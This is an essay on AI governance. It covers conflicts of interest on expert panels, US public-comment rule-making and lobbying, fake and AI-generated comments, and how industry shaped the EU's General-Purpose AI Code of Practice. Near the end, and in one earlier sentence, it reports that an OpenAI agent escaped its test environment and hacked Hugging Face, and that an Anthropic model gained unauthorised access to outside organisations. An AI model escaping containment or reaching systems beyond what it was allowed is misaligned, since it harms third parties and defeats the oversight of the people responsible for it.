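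The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and from having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must publish declarations of interest. The ban applies only during their term, so former employees of AI companies can serve. The Regulation does not expressly forbid owning shares in a developer, but members must declare any that could compromise their independence.

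The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal test for systemic risk. If all 60 members are in post, an alert needs 31 votes. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or require the developer to take action. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission could also classify the model as a systemic risk, which would bring further duties.

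The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do about an alert, starting when it has all the information it has asked for. It may close the alert without taking any action, and the Regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons. If a third of the panel's members agree, the member leading a task can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer. Oddly, the AI Office must explain a refusal of this request, even though it is less serious than an alert.

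These rules protect the panel from companies better than they protect it from the Commission, which chooses the members, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and helps run the secretariat. The panel can still issue alerts on its own initiative, so the Commission cannot simply keep a subject off the panel's agenda. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that by late November the panel had supplied questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped their developers' control. It does not mention any alerts.

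The International AI Safety Report has no regulatory powers. It grew out of a summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Britain chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who now also sits on the EU panel, to lead it. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers. The report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and ways of managing them, but does not recommend policies. The second edition came out in February 2026. No statute or treaty governs the report, so no law bars people with industry ties from contributing, and no government has to respond to its findings. AI companies have commented on drafts, but the independent writers decide what goes in.

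The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the most political method of appointment. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates (Guterres, *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). The Secretary-General then proposed 40 names to the General Assembly, which approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Desmarais (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Russia, China and US allies in Europe voted in favour. This broad support makes it hard for any one company or government to control the panel, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has rejected it.

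Minkara says the UN panel's members come from universities, the private sector, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve in a personal capacity for three years. The founding resolution excludes UN employees and requires members to disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes an annual scientific assessment for governments to discuss, but no government or developer has to respond to it.

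### Exclusion or balance

AI regulators face a shortage of experts without ties to developers, and the FDA has long faced a milder version of the same problem. The Searle Civil Justice Institute says that the qualifications that make someone useful on a drug committee often also lead to financial ties with drug companies. The FDA's problem is milder because a heart specialist can learn a great deal about heart drugs by treating patients, while outsiders have no comparable way to learn about a model that its developer has not released.

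Supporters of strict exclusion can cite how sponsors' advisers voted in Pham-Kanter's data. They can also argue that people are bad at noticing their own bias. The Incidental Economist describes a study in which only 5% of radiation oncologists thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect others in their field. Disclosure makes others aware of a bias but does not remove it. Companies' experts can also contribute without sitting on the panel. The EU panel can hold public-record hearings with interested parties, so an engineer from OpenAI could explain how a test works without voting on whether it is good enough.

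The case for disclosure with balanced membership is that a panel needs expertise to ask questions as well as to assess the answers. Someone who has never worked on a frontier model may not notice that a developer's answer is evasive. A balanced panel would seat experts from rival companies beside academics and campaigners, publish everyone's interests and rely on members to challenge each other. The EU's separate Advisory Forum works along these lines. In November 2026 it elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

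Pham-Kanter's finding about members with ties to several firms seems to support balance, but it may not carry over to AI. A drug committee usually votes on one company's product, and that company's rivals might be glad to see it fail. An AI panel will often advise on a rule or testing method that applies to every developer. Experts from three leading companies could sincerely agree on an expensive test that all three already run, even though it would hurt a start-up. Someone who works for a frontier developer and owns its shares also has a strong tie to one firm, and so looks more like the members who did show a bias.

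Seats for the public do not guarantee balance either. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined FDA committee members who were also active in advocacy groups. At some meetings, more than half of the patient and consumer representatives had ties to industry-funded groups, according to RAPS's *Study*. An AI panel with seats for civil society would need to ask who funds those members' organisations.

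Neither approach deals with what the National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* calls intellectual bias, which can affect a member with no financial stake. A researcher who has spent years arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe, or that it could not, may find it hard to accept contrary evidence. Excluding everyone with strong views would leave few experts, so the appointing official should look for people who disagree with each other. Publishing dissenting opinions would also help outsiders spot a panel that the official had packed.

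For AI, it seems better to exclude people with conflicts of interest from voting seats, as long as the panel can get the information that insiders have. The Commission found 60 experts under such a rule, so there are enough qualified people for at least one panel. Access to insiders' information is less certain because the AI Office decides which of the panel's requests go to developers. If the Office often refused, the panel would have to rely largely on what developers chose to publish.

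## Public comment on proposed rules

Anyone can comment on a proposed US federal regulation, whereas officials choose who sits on an expert panel. A start-up or a retired engineer has the same legal right as a frontier developer to submit written comments and have them considered. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 grants that right, and the FRONTIER Act would apply section 553 to every rule made under its authority.

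### How notice and comment works

After considering comments on its proposal, the agency issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, as *Administrative Conference & Empirical Research* (2015) explains. This statement is usually long because the agency must respond to significant comments, though it doesn't have to agree with them. It need not respond to comments that merely condemn the rule. Suppose the Under Secretary for AI Security proposed that every developer test whether its models could help someone make nerve agents, and a small developer objected that only three laboratories could run the test. The agency could keep the requirement, but it would have to explain why the shortage of laboratories didn't matter or how it would deal with it.

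For decades, courts treated an agency's duty to respond to significant public comments as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), according to Levin (2025), the Supreme Court first described it as a procedural duty that the Administrative Procedure Act itself imposes. Under either view, a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

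Agencies also consult the public on AI through requests for information, which have much less legal force. The agency asks questions, usually before it has drafted anything. The request binds nobody, and the agency need not respond to the replies or ever write a rule. This suits an agency that is still working out what the problem is, but someone who sends a careful reply may never learn whether anyone read it, and has nothing to challenge in court if nobody did.

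### Whose comments change rules

The best-known evidence that business has more influence than other commenters comes from *A Bias Towards Business?*, in which Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies since 2016 and used language models to match them to agencies' responses and to individual provisions. They could link only about 18% of the comments to any response. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. They took wording directly from 11% of the comments matched to provisions they modified and 26% of those matched to provisions they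 added. These last two figures cover only provisions that changed, so they do not show how likely an agency is to use wording from an ordinary comment.

Agencies also often respond to comments without changing the rule. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. About two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this because they want a record they can defend in court while keeping the policy they prefer. A long reply to a large company may therefore mean that the agency rejected its comment.

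The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that, in rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They granted more than half of the requests for clearer wording but significantly fewer of the requests for a different policy. Agencies gave their most detailed answers to comments on a rule's legal foundation, but those comments rarely changed the policy.

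Comments may not be the main reason that rules change. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) split 29 Environmental Protection Agency proposals into 12,243 separate obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, and checked what happened to each. Commenters addressed only 684 of them, but the agency revised more than half of the total, so at least 89% of its revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. The agency revised obligations with five or more commenters more often than the rest (69% against 51.5%), but the difference within a single rule-making could be due to chance. It revised obligations that commenters opposed about as often as those they supported.

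The method may have missed some relevant comments, and it counts small edits as revisions. Even so, the gap is so wide that other factors, such as reconsideration within the agency or pressure from the White House, probably explain most of the changes. The gap also suggests another explanation for Yackee and Yackee's result. A company that comments on a rule has often talked to the officials as well, so its comment may have had little effect even when the rule changes in its favor.

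Fan and Yao think the inequality begins before the agency reads any comments, because not everyone has the staff to find the clause that matters, understand it and contest it in time. They could identify organisations only roughly, from the titles of comments, so their evidence on different types of commenter is weaker than their evidence on revisions.

Members of Congress also comment on proposed rules. Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026) examined their letters about rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed between 2010 and 2022. The SEC responded more to better comments, but no more to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members. This is mildly reassuring about political pressure, although Kinnard measured responses by citations, and Love's work shows that a citation can mean very little.

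### Private meetings before and after the proposal

American agencies generally do not have to disclose whom they meet before they publish a proposal. The financial regulators that carried out the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 chose to disclose these meetings, which gave researchers an unusual view of this stage of rule-making. One part of the Act, the Volcker rule, restricts banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. Congress left many of the rule's terms for regulators to define.

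*Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) examines five agencies' logs of outside contacts on the Volcker Rule, from the signing of the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 to the proposed rule in October 2011. Banks and other financial firms, with their trade groups and lawyers, accounted for 93.1% of the contacts. Everyone else, including unions, campaign groups and the rule's sponsors, accounted for 6.9%. JPMorgan Chase appears 27 times, and all the non-industry groups together appear 31 times.

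These figures count organisations rather than meetings, so one session at the SEC with four unions counts as four contacts. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* counts meetings up to the final rule, and lists at least 111 with Wall Street groups and 18 with supporters of reform, which is still about six to one. The meetings also differed in quality. The head of Goldman Sachs met the SEC's chair and two senior officials with no other company present, while unions and campaigners nearly always had to share a meeting.

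Krawiec had expected some parts of the industry to argue against others. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed a strict rule, but they asked for a loose one because banks invested in their funds. Large investors, whom the sponsors said the rule would protect, hardly took part. So a regulator cannot assume that rival firms will correct each other's claims. An AI start-up that depends on a frontier developer for investment or model access may have similar reasons to keep quiet.

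None of this shows that the banks got what they wanted, because Krawiec measured attempts at influence. The Nation, a left-wing magazine, concluded that the outnumbered reformers had made a real difference to the final rule. The sponsors kept meeting regulators, and Krawiec cites earlier research that found interest groups had less influence on rules that Congress watched closely.

Companies get another chance to lobby in private when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews an agency's draft. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rule. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. The review is also where a president's staff can most easily alter a rule for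 political reasons, so a record of outside meetings would be useful against distortion by either companies or the president's staff.

### What commenters told the government about AI

Tran and colleagues are the first to compare in detail the evidence that different groups give American regulators about AI. They collected 40 dockets from ten federal agencies, some proposing rules and others requesting information. Each dealt closely with AI and led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

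The dockets held 13,698 comments. The team removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, then removed duplicates and unusable files, leaving 2,664. A language model extracted the citations. In a test set, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations that human readers had marked, depending on the type of citation. The team then sorted the commenters into six groups and compared how much each group cited, adjusting statistically for comment length, docket and repeated comments from the same organisation.

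Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. In comments of equal length, trade associations cited 1.7 times as much as businesses, governments 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. Individuals cited 38% less than businesses. Universities led mainly in citations to research articles, while businesses mostly cited websites.

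Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work, because earlier research on public health had found that industry did this more than others. In AI, businesses did not do it noticeably more than other groups. More than half of the 779 organisations in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them produced 55% of all self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Preprints (papers posted before peer review) made up 42% of all research cited, with no reliable difference between groups.

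The team found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. But that theory is largely about how much companies submit, and the team adjusted for length, which removes volume from the comparison. A company that sends 80 pages may have a lower citation rate than a university that sends eight and still take up most of the agency's time. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited law and government sources heavily. Companies may be leaving that work to them, in which case the figures for businesses understate what industry as a whole supplies.

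Counting citations also misses a frontier developer's most valuable evidence, its unpublished test results. These have no citation, and the developer can describe them in a comment or leave them out. Citing many sources does not make a commenter neutral either. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning people who widen the range of options officials consider, because these groups draw on every type of source. But the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported, and a campaign group can cite court cases, statistics and journal articles that all support the same policy.

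The study measures how much evidence commenters cited, not whether it influenced regulation. Many of the dockets have not produced a regulation, so there was no outcome to test. The study also provides little information about ordinary people, who wrote at least 8,327 of the short comments that the team removed. Still, the findings give officials a reason to ask companies for more evidence. If a developer calls for evidence-based policy but cites less evidence than a typical campaign group, officials can reasonably ask what it has left out.

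### Fake comments and AI-written comments

An agency is supposed to weigh arguments, so a thousand copies of one argument should count for little more than the first. Campaign groups still send form letters, partly to show that people care. When regulators asked for views before studying the Volcker rule, they received about 8,000 letters, and Krawiec found that 7,316 of them were versions of a single form letter. The 515 people who wrote their own letters averaged 86 words, mostly about their anger at the banks, while trade associations averaged 4,027 words and argued over definitions.

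Those form letters came from a campaign by groups that openly asked their members to write. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* distinguishes between mass comments, comments sent under a false name, and comments generated or submitted by a computer. A campaign can involve any of these without the others.

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received between 22 and 25 million comments, by different counts, on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fraudulent and that broadband companies had spent $8.2 million to create the appearance of public support, according to Longterm Wiki's *Companies & Partisans Hack Democracy to Undermine Your Voice*. The Verge's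 *FCC’s net neutrality rollback overwhelmed by bogus industry comments, investigation finds* reports that some of the country's largest providers were behind the campaign. Others submitted comments using automated software and stolen identities. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking* describes names taken from hacked databases and from email accounts that no longer existed.

The fake comments probably had little effect on the arguments that the FCC answered. Unusually, the agency cited individual comments by number, and Spangher and colleagues mention earlier work that traced about 1,200 links between those comments and the agency's responses. The fakes did harm by making it look, in the comment totals, as though millions of people had taken a side, and by using real people's names without their consent.

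AI makes such campaigns cheaper and harder to spot. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that automation and AI had helped produce floods of comments on energy projects and environmental rules, and that some agencies were considering new screening systems (quoted in Political Wire, *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process*, 2026). Oliver writes in *The IRS Can't Tell Who's Real Anymore*, citing a GAO report, that a growing share of comments on tax rules is AI-generated and that the IRS cannot reliably identify them. The size of that share is therefore not known precisely.

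Software is unlikely to identify AI-written or duplicate comments reliably any time soon. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reviews research showing that AI-text detectors can fail when someone paraphrases or translates the text, and that some wrongly flag certain groups of writers more than others. Filters for duplicates are weak too. The Volcker regulators set aside 6,550 identical letters and described the remaining 1,450 as individual perspectives, but Krawiec found that 766 of those were the same form letter with small changes. A language model can rewrite a letter thousands of times with much larger changes.

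A large number of unique, technical comments would be harder for an agency to handle than the same number of identical ones, because each unique comment might raise a significant point that needs an answer. But AI could help a start-up without a lawyer write a comment worth answering, and an agency that threw out everything that looked machine-written would lose those comments too.

Spangher and colleagues asked several AI models to comment on 558 real proposals and compared the results with people's comments. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched one that a human commenter had made. Of GPT-5 mini's claims, 5% opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's claims. For most models, the comments agreed least with those from labour unions. Instructing the models to write as particular groups did not fix this. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which is well behind today's best,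 so current systems may do better. The finding also matters for agencies, at least seven of which report using AI to help analyse comments. An official who asked one of these models to predict objections to a rule would hear too little about workers' safety.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would give each agency a year to adopt a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments. A sensible policy would verify identity when a commenter claims to be a particular person or company, and otherwise judge comments on their arguments, regardless of who or what wrote them.

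### Three sets of rules in 180 days

The FRONTIER Act would leave very little time for public comment. Section 3 of the U.S. House bill requires three sets of rules within 180 days of enactment. The first covers the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks. The second governs the licensing of independent verification organisations (IVOs), including how they prove their independence, what their assessments must cover and how they can lose their licence. The third defines which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger further duties.

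If the new office allowed 60 days for comments, it would have the other 120 of its 180 days to hire staff, draft three proposals, read the comments, answer the significant ones and publish the final rules. The agencies that wrote the Volcker Rule already had staff and lawyers, but they took almost 15 months to publish a proposal and more than three years to publish the final rule. The comparison is pessimistic because several agencies had to agree on the text, but 180 days still looks unrealistic for an office that starts with no staff.

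Missing the deadline for the first set of rules would do only moderate harm, because developers would still have to publish frameworks a year after enactment, and the bill itself lists what these must contain. Delaying the second set would matter more, since no IVO can get a licence until the licensing rules exist.

Meeting the deadline by copying the largest developers could be worse than missing it. The quickest way to write minimum requirements for frameworks is to start from the ones those companies already publish. They would then have little to change, and a newcomer would have to adopt methods designed for someone else's models. The third set of rules could also favor established developers, who update their models constantly and would want only the biggest updates to count. They could support that position with detailed engineering data on the first day of the comment period.

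The office might also try to skip public comment. Section 553 lets an agency do so for "good cause", and the bill does not remove the exemption. *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures* reports that agencies avoided notice and comment for 35% of major rules and claimed good cause in 77% of those cases. A court might not accept a tight deadline as good cause, but developers would have spent months complying before it ruled.

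Rushing legislation can limit who is consulted. The European Commission recently fast-tracked several packages of laws meant to simplify EU rules, and held targeted online meetings that individual citizens could not easily join. Most attendees represented interest organisations, according to *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026). Critics say some of the packages amounted to deregulation.

There is still a good argument for speed. A rule that took as long as the Volcker rule might arrive after the models it was written for were no longer in use, and the government would meanwhile keep improvising, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI in June. It would be better to stagger the deadlines. The office could finish the licensing rules first, since nothing else can replace them, and spend a year on the other two. Congress should also require an early review of all three. The bill provides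 for a yearly review of the framework rules but sets no date for revisiting the licensing rules or the definition of a major change, so a hurried mistake in either could go uncorrected.

### Making comment fairer

The easiest remedy is to log private meetings. Agencies did this for Dodd-Frank, though not always well. The Federal Reserve recorded what each side argued, while some entries at other agencies recorded only that the parties met to discuss the Volcker rule. A useful log would include the names of everyone present, what they asked for and any documents they left, with security details removed. It should start when the law passes and continue through White House review. The rule-making section of the FRONTIER Act requires no such log. Logging did not stop the banks from dominating the Dodd-Frank meetings, and some lobbyists would move to informal calls. But a log would let courts,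 journalists and competitors compare a company's requests with the final rule, and it would expose favours from politicians as readily as favours from officials.

Publishing drafts early would bring outsiders in before officials have settled on an approach. The Volcker regulators invited comments before their study, but they had no draft for people to react to, and most of the comments they received were copies of a form letter. A start-up can say far more about a proposed clause than about a general question. Large companies would also get another round of comments, though, and would use it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that agencies plan which kinds of expertise they need at each stage, and publish with each proposed and final rule a statement of how participation affected it. A president could order much of this without a new law.

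Early drafts do not help people who lack the time or skill to read them. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes individuals sending mass comments with little new information, while organised interests send enormous ones that seem designed for later lawsuits. Public money could narrow that gap, for example by paying a university laboratory to test a claim in a developer's comment, or an engineer to help small firms write their own comments. If Fan and Yao are right about where the inequality begins, this money would address it there. Whoever awards the grants could favour commenters who agree with them, so the office writing the rule should not choose the recipients. Small groups can also gain influence by forming coalitions. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies are especially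 likely to change rules for coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

A public advocate, an official whose job is to argue for people missing from the docket, would go further. One could have helped the passengers who overpaid for flights under the Civil Aeronautics Board. Kinnard's results suggest that an advocate who wrote good comments would get answers even without much political power. But it is unclear whom an AI advocate would represent. Someone worried about a biological attack may want strict testing of every capable model, while a start-up founder wants an exemption. Both are absent when officials meet a frontier developer, and one advocate could not argue honestly for both. Separate advocates for safety and competition would be better, each with a fixed term and a right to see the meeting log.

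## Drafting rules together with industry and civil society

Under notice and comment, outsiders react to a text officials have already written. A government can also bring in companies, campaigners and academics earlier, hoping people who helped shape a rule will understand it better and oppose it less. The EU tried this with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how a developer can meet the AI Act's duties on documentation, copyright and systemic risk.

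Although signing this voluntary code does not bring the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, it spares a developer the work of proving that some other method is good enough. Most developers would rather avoid that work, so the people who shaped the code also strongly influenced what the law means in practice.

### How the EU wrote the code

Article 56 of the AI Act gave the Commission's AI Office until 2 May 2025 to have a code of practice ready. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reproduces the article, which lets the Office invite all providers (companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market) to help draw up the code. Civil society groups, universities and other businesses "may support the process", so the law gave developers a special role before drafting began.

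The European AI Office opened applications on 30 July 2024. Its *Call for expression of interest* required developers to have operations in the EU, or real plans for them, and organisations to be in the EU's register of lobbyists. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They could choose among four working groups on transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, reducing those risks, and developers' internal governance.

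The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs, and these experts, not the participants, wrote every draft of the code. In each round they published a draft, took written comments for about two weeks, discussed the draft with the working groups online, met the developers in a separate workshop, and then revised it.

The first draft of the code came out on 14 November 2024 and drew on more than 430 responses to an earlier consultation. The second followed on 19 December, with working group meetings in the week of 13 January, so much of the reading time fell over Christmas. Participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft, published on 11 March 2025. The chairs finished the code on 10 July, ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

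With 1,000 participants, each had little chance to speak. According to MediaLaws, each working group had about 300 members and each meeting had ten speaking slots, so three rounds of meetings would let at most 30 people in each group speak. The others could answer polls, send in questions and fill in a questionnaire. The call said the final code should reflect submissions "as far as possible", but unlike the rules for American agencies, it did not require the chairs to answer significant objections.

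### Two provisions, from draft to draft

The second draft divided risks into two lists. Developers of the most advanced models had to assess every risk on the first list, which included large-scale illegal discrimination. The second list was optional. *Coded for Privileged Access*, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published with LobbyControl in April 2025, describes confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for illegal discrimination to move to the optional list. The third draft moved it there, and developers then had to consider it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's most advanced capabilities.

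This is better evidence of influence than most accusations of capture offer, because a specific request was followed by a matching change. But it doesn't show that the request caused the change. The AI Act defines systemic risks as risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a fairly simple model can discriminate when an employer uses it to screen job applications. The chairs could have moved the item for that reason alone. They could also have defended leaving it where it was, because the Act's definition mentions harm to fundamental rights.

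The final code requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Brando Benifei, a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) who helped negotiate the AI Act, said MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final draft. The companies did not get everything they wanted, but illegal discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

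Copyright caused even more argument. The second draft asked developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the draft's copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft asked only for reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information about such datasets. The European Parliament's research service notes that the final code has five copyright measures (EPRS, 2025). None of them requires developers to check datasets they obtained from others.

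Technology companies had also opposed a measure on lawful access to protected works, with less success. Developers that sign the code promise not to get around paywalls and to keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites. The promise leaves a large gap because it covers only a developer's own crawling, not collections of pirated books compiled by others. The abandoned measure on outside datasets could have helped to close that gap.

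The third draft had 18 commitments and the final code has 12. The entire reduction was in the safety and security part, which went from 16 commitments to 10. This does not prove the code became weaker, since the chairs could have combined commitments without dropping any duties.

### Who could talk to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that developers had privileged access throughout. About 30 companies, nearly half of them American, could attend the separate workshops, while some 350 other organisations could not. In the general meetings, participants could not unmute themselves or write comments, and reacted to speakers with emojis. They submitted questions beforehand and voted for their favourites. The AI Office usually considered the top ten, although insiders said it sometimes avoided controversial questions.

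The AI Office had promised to make the developers' discussions transparent, for example by giving minutes to all participants. According to the campaign groups' sources, the participants never received them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) supports the claim about timing, since its next steps include the chairs' plan to invite civil society and downstream companies (those that build products on other firms' models) to extra workshops.

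Much of the detail comes from anonymous insiders who spoke to groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, so it deserves some caution. The main charge does not depend on their accounts, because the official call reserved workshops for developers.

The evidence about the last few weeks is thinner. In June 2025, Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati, a think-tank researcher, wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading American companies had held bilateral meetings with the Commission and seen the latest text when others had not. They did not document this. In July a group of MEPs complained that most developers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament about significant late changes. They said the Commission had allowed public transparency measures to be removed and provisions on risk to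 be weakened. The two accounts agree about companies' access to the text, but they may share a source.

The two campaign groups also objected to the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One contractor, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Insiders said the contractors reviewed or summarised written comments. The chairs had hundreds of submissions and a few weeks between drafts, so they may have relied heavily on such summaries, though there is no evidence that the contractors slanted them.

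The Commission said it met developers separately because they were the "main addressees" of the code. It also denied favouring anyone. A spokesperson said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend.

A better defence of the workshops is that developers know which tests are feasible and what they cost, and they will not describe a security weakness to 1,000 people. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaign groups he saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society at all. This defence justifies some private meetings, but not withholding edited minutes or making everyone else wait until March for a workshop.

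Industry, by contrast, thought the process was unfair to developers. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed them. Developers did make up less than a tenth of the organisations, but most of the others never met the chairs in a small group. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The Computer & Communications Industry Association said the final code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, and that its provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

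Each side had a reason to complain about the code whatever it contained, especially while the chairs could still change it, so complaints from both sides do not show that it is balanced.

### Signatures as a bargaining chip

The Commission needed companies to sign the code, and independent chairs could not remove that pressure. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU came to judge the code's success by whether the large American companies signed it. A company could then win concessions by threatening not to sign. The US government also pressed the Commission, and sent it a letter objecting to the code. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

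If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules through an implementing act, a binding measure adopted with member states' involvement. It could also give the code general validity across the EU, whether or not companies signed. A more credible threat to do either would have made companies' refusal to sign less damaging to the Commission, but it was poorly placed to make that threat while promising lighter regulation.

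The Commission judged the code adequate on 1 August 2025. According to MediaLaws, the Commission largely sidestepped the complaints about procedure in its opinion. By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

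Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Meta announced its refusal to sign in February 2025, months before the code was final. They take this as a sign that the code's content had little to do with the decision. Corporate Europe Observatory describes Meta's position as a threat not to sign without significant changes, which would make it ordinary bargaining. In either case, further concessions did not persuade Meta to sign.

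### The code in enforcement

Before it could fine anyone, the AI Office worked mostly through private conversations. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" and describes them as the preferred first tool even after August 2026. In February 2026 the Office also set up a taskforce of signatories to help them apply the code consistently. The Office chairs the taskforce, which gives signatories a regular opportunity to discuss what vague commitments mean. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who see a risk of capture when companies help implement the rules that govern them.

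Commitment 8 of the EU's GPAI Code of Practice requires developers to assign responsibility for managing systemic risk and to promote a healthy "risk culture". *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report the European Commission published in October 2026, more than a year after the code was finished, explains how to interpret this commitment and offers a detailed checklist for one of its three measures. Loose wording makes a text easier for many parties to accept, but it postpones part of the argument until fewer of them are present.

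The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have signed the voluntary code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The code has thus become the benchmark even for companies that did not sign it.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no request about security because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered informal requests, received questions about copyright. It makes sense to save formal powers for companies that don't cooperate. But the dialogues are private, so a competitor cannot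 tell whether a company avoided a formal request by giving good answers or by having good relations with the Office.

Signing the code has not protected companies from scrutiny. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had signed. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

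The code cannot settle the hardest legal question in these cases, which is whether the AI Act covers them. The Act exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the Act applies to such failures.

### Negotiated rule-making in the United States

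American agencies have a procedure that gives participants more power than the EU did. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency can form a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, to represent the interests that a rule would affect, and the agency has a seat on it. The committee tries to agree on a draft, which every member must accept unless the committee chooses a different definition of agreement. The agency then normally publishes the agreed text as its proposed rule for public comment.

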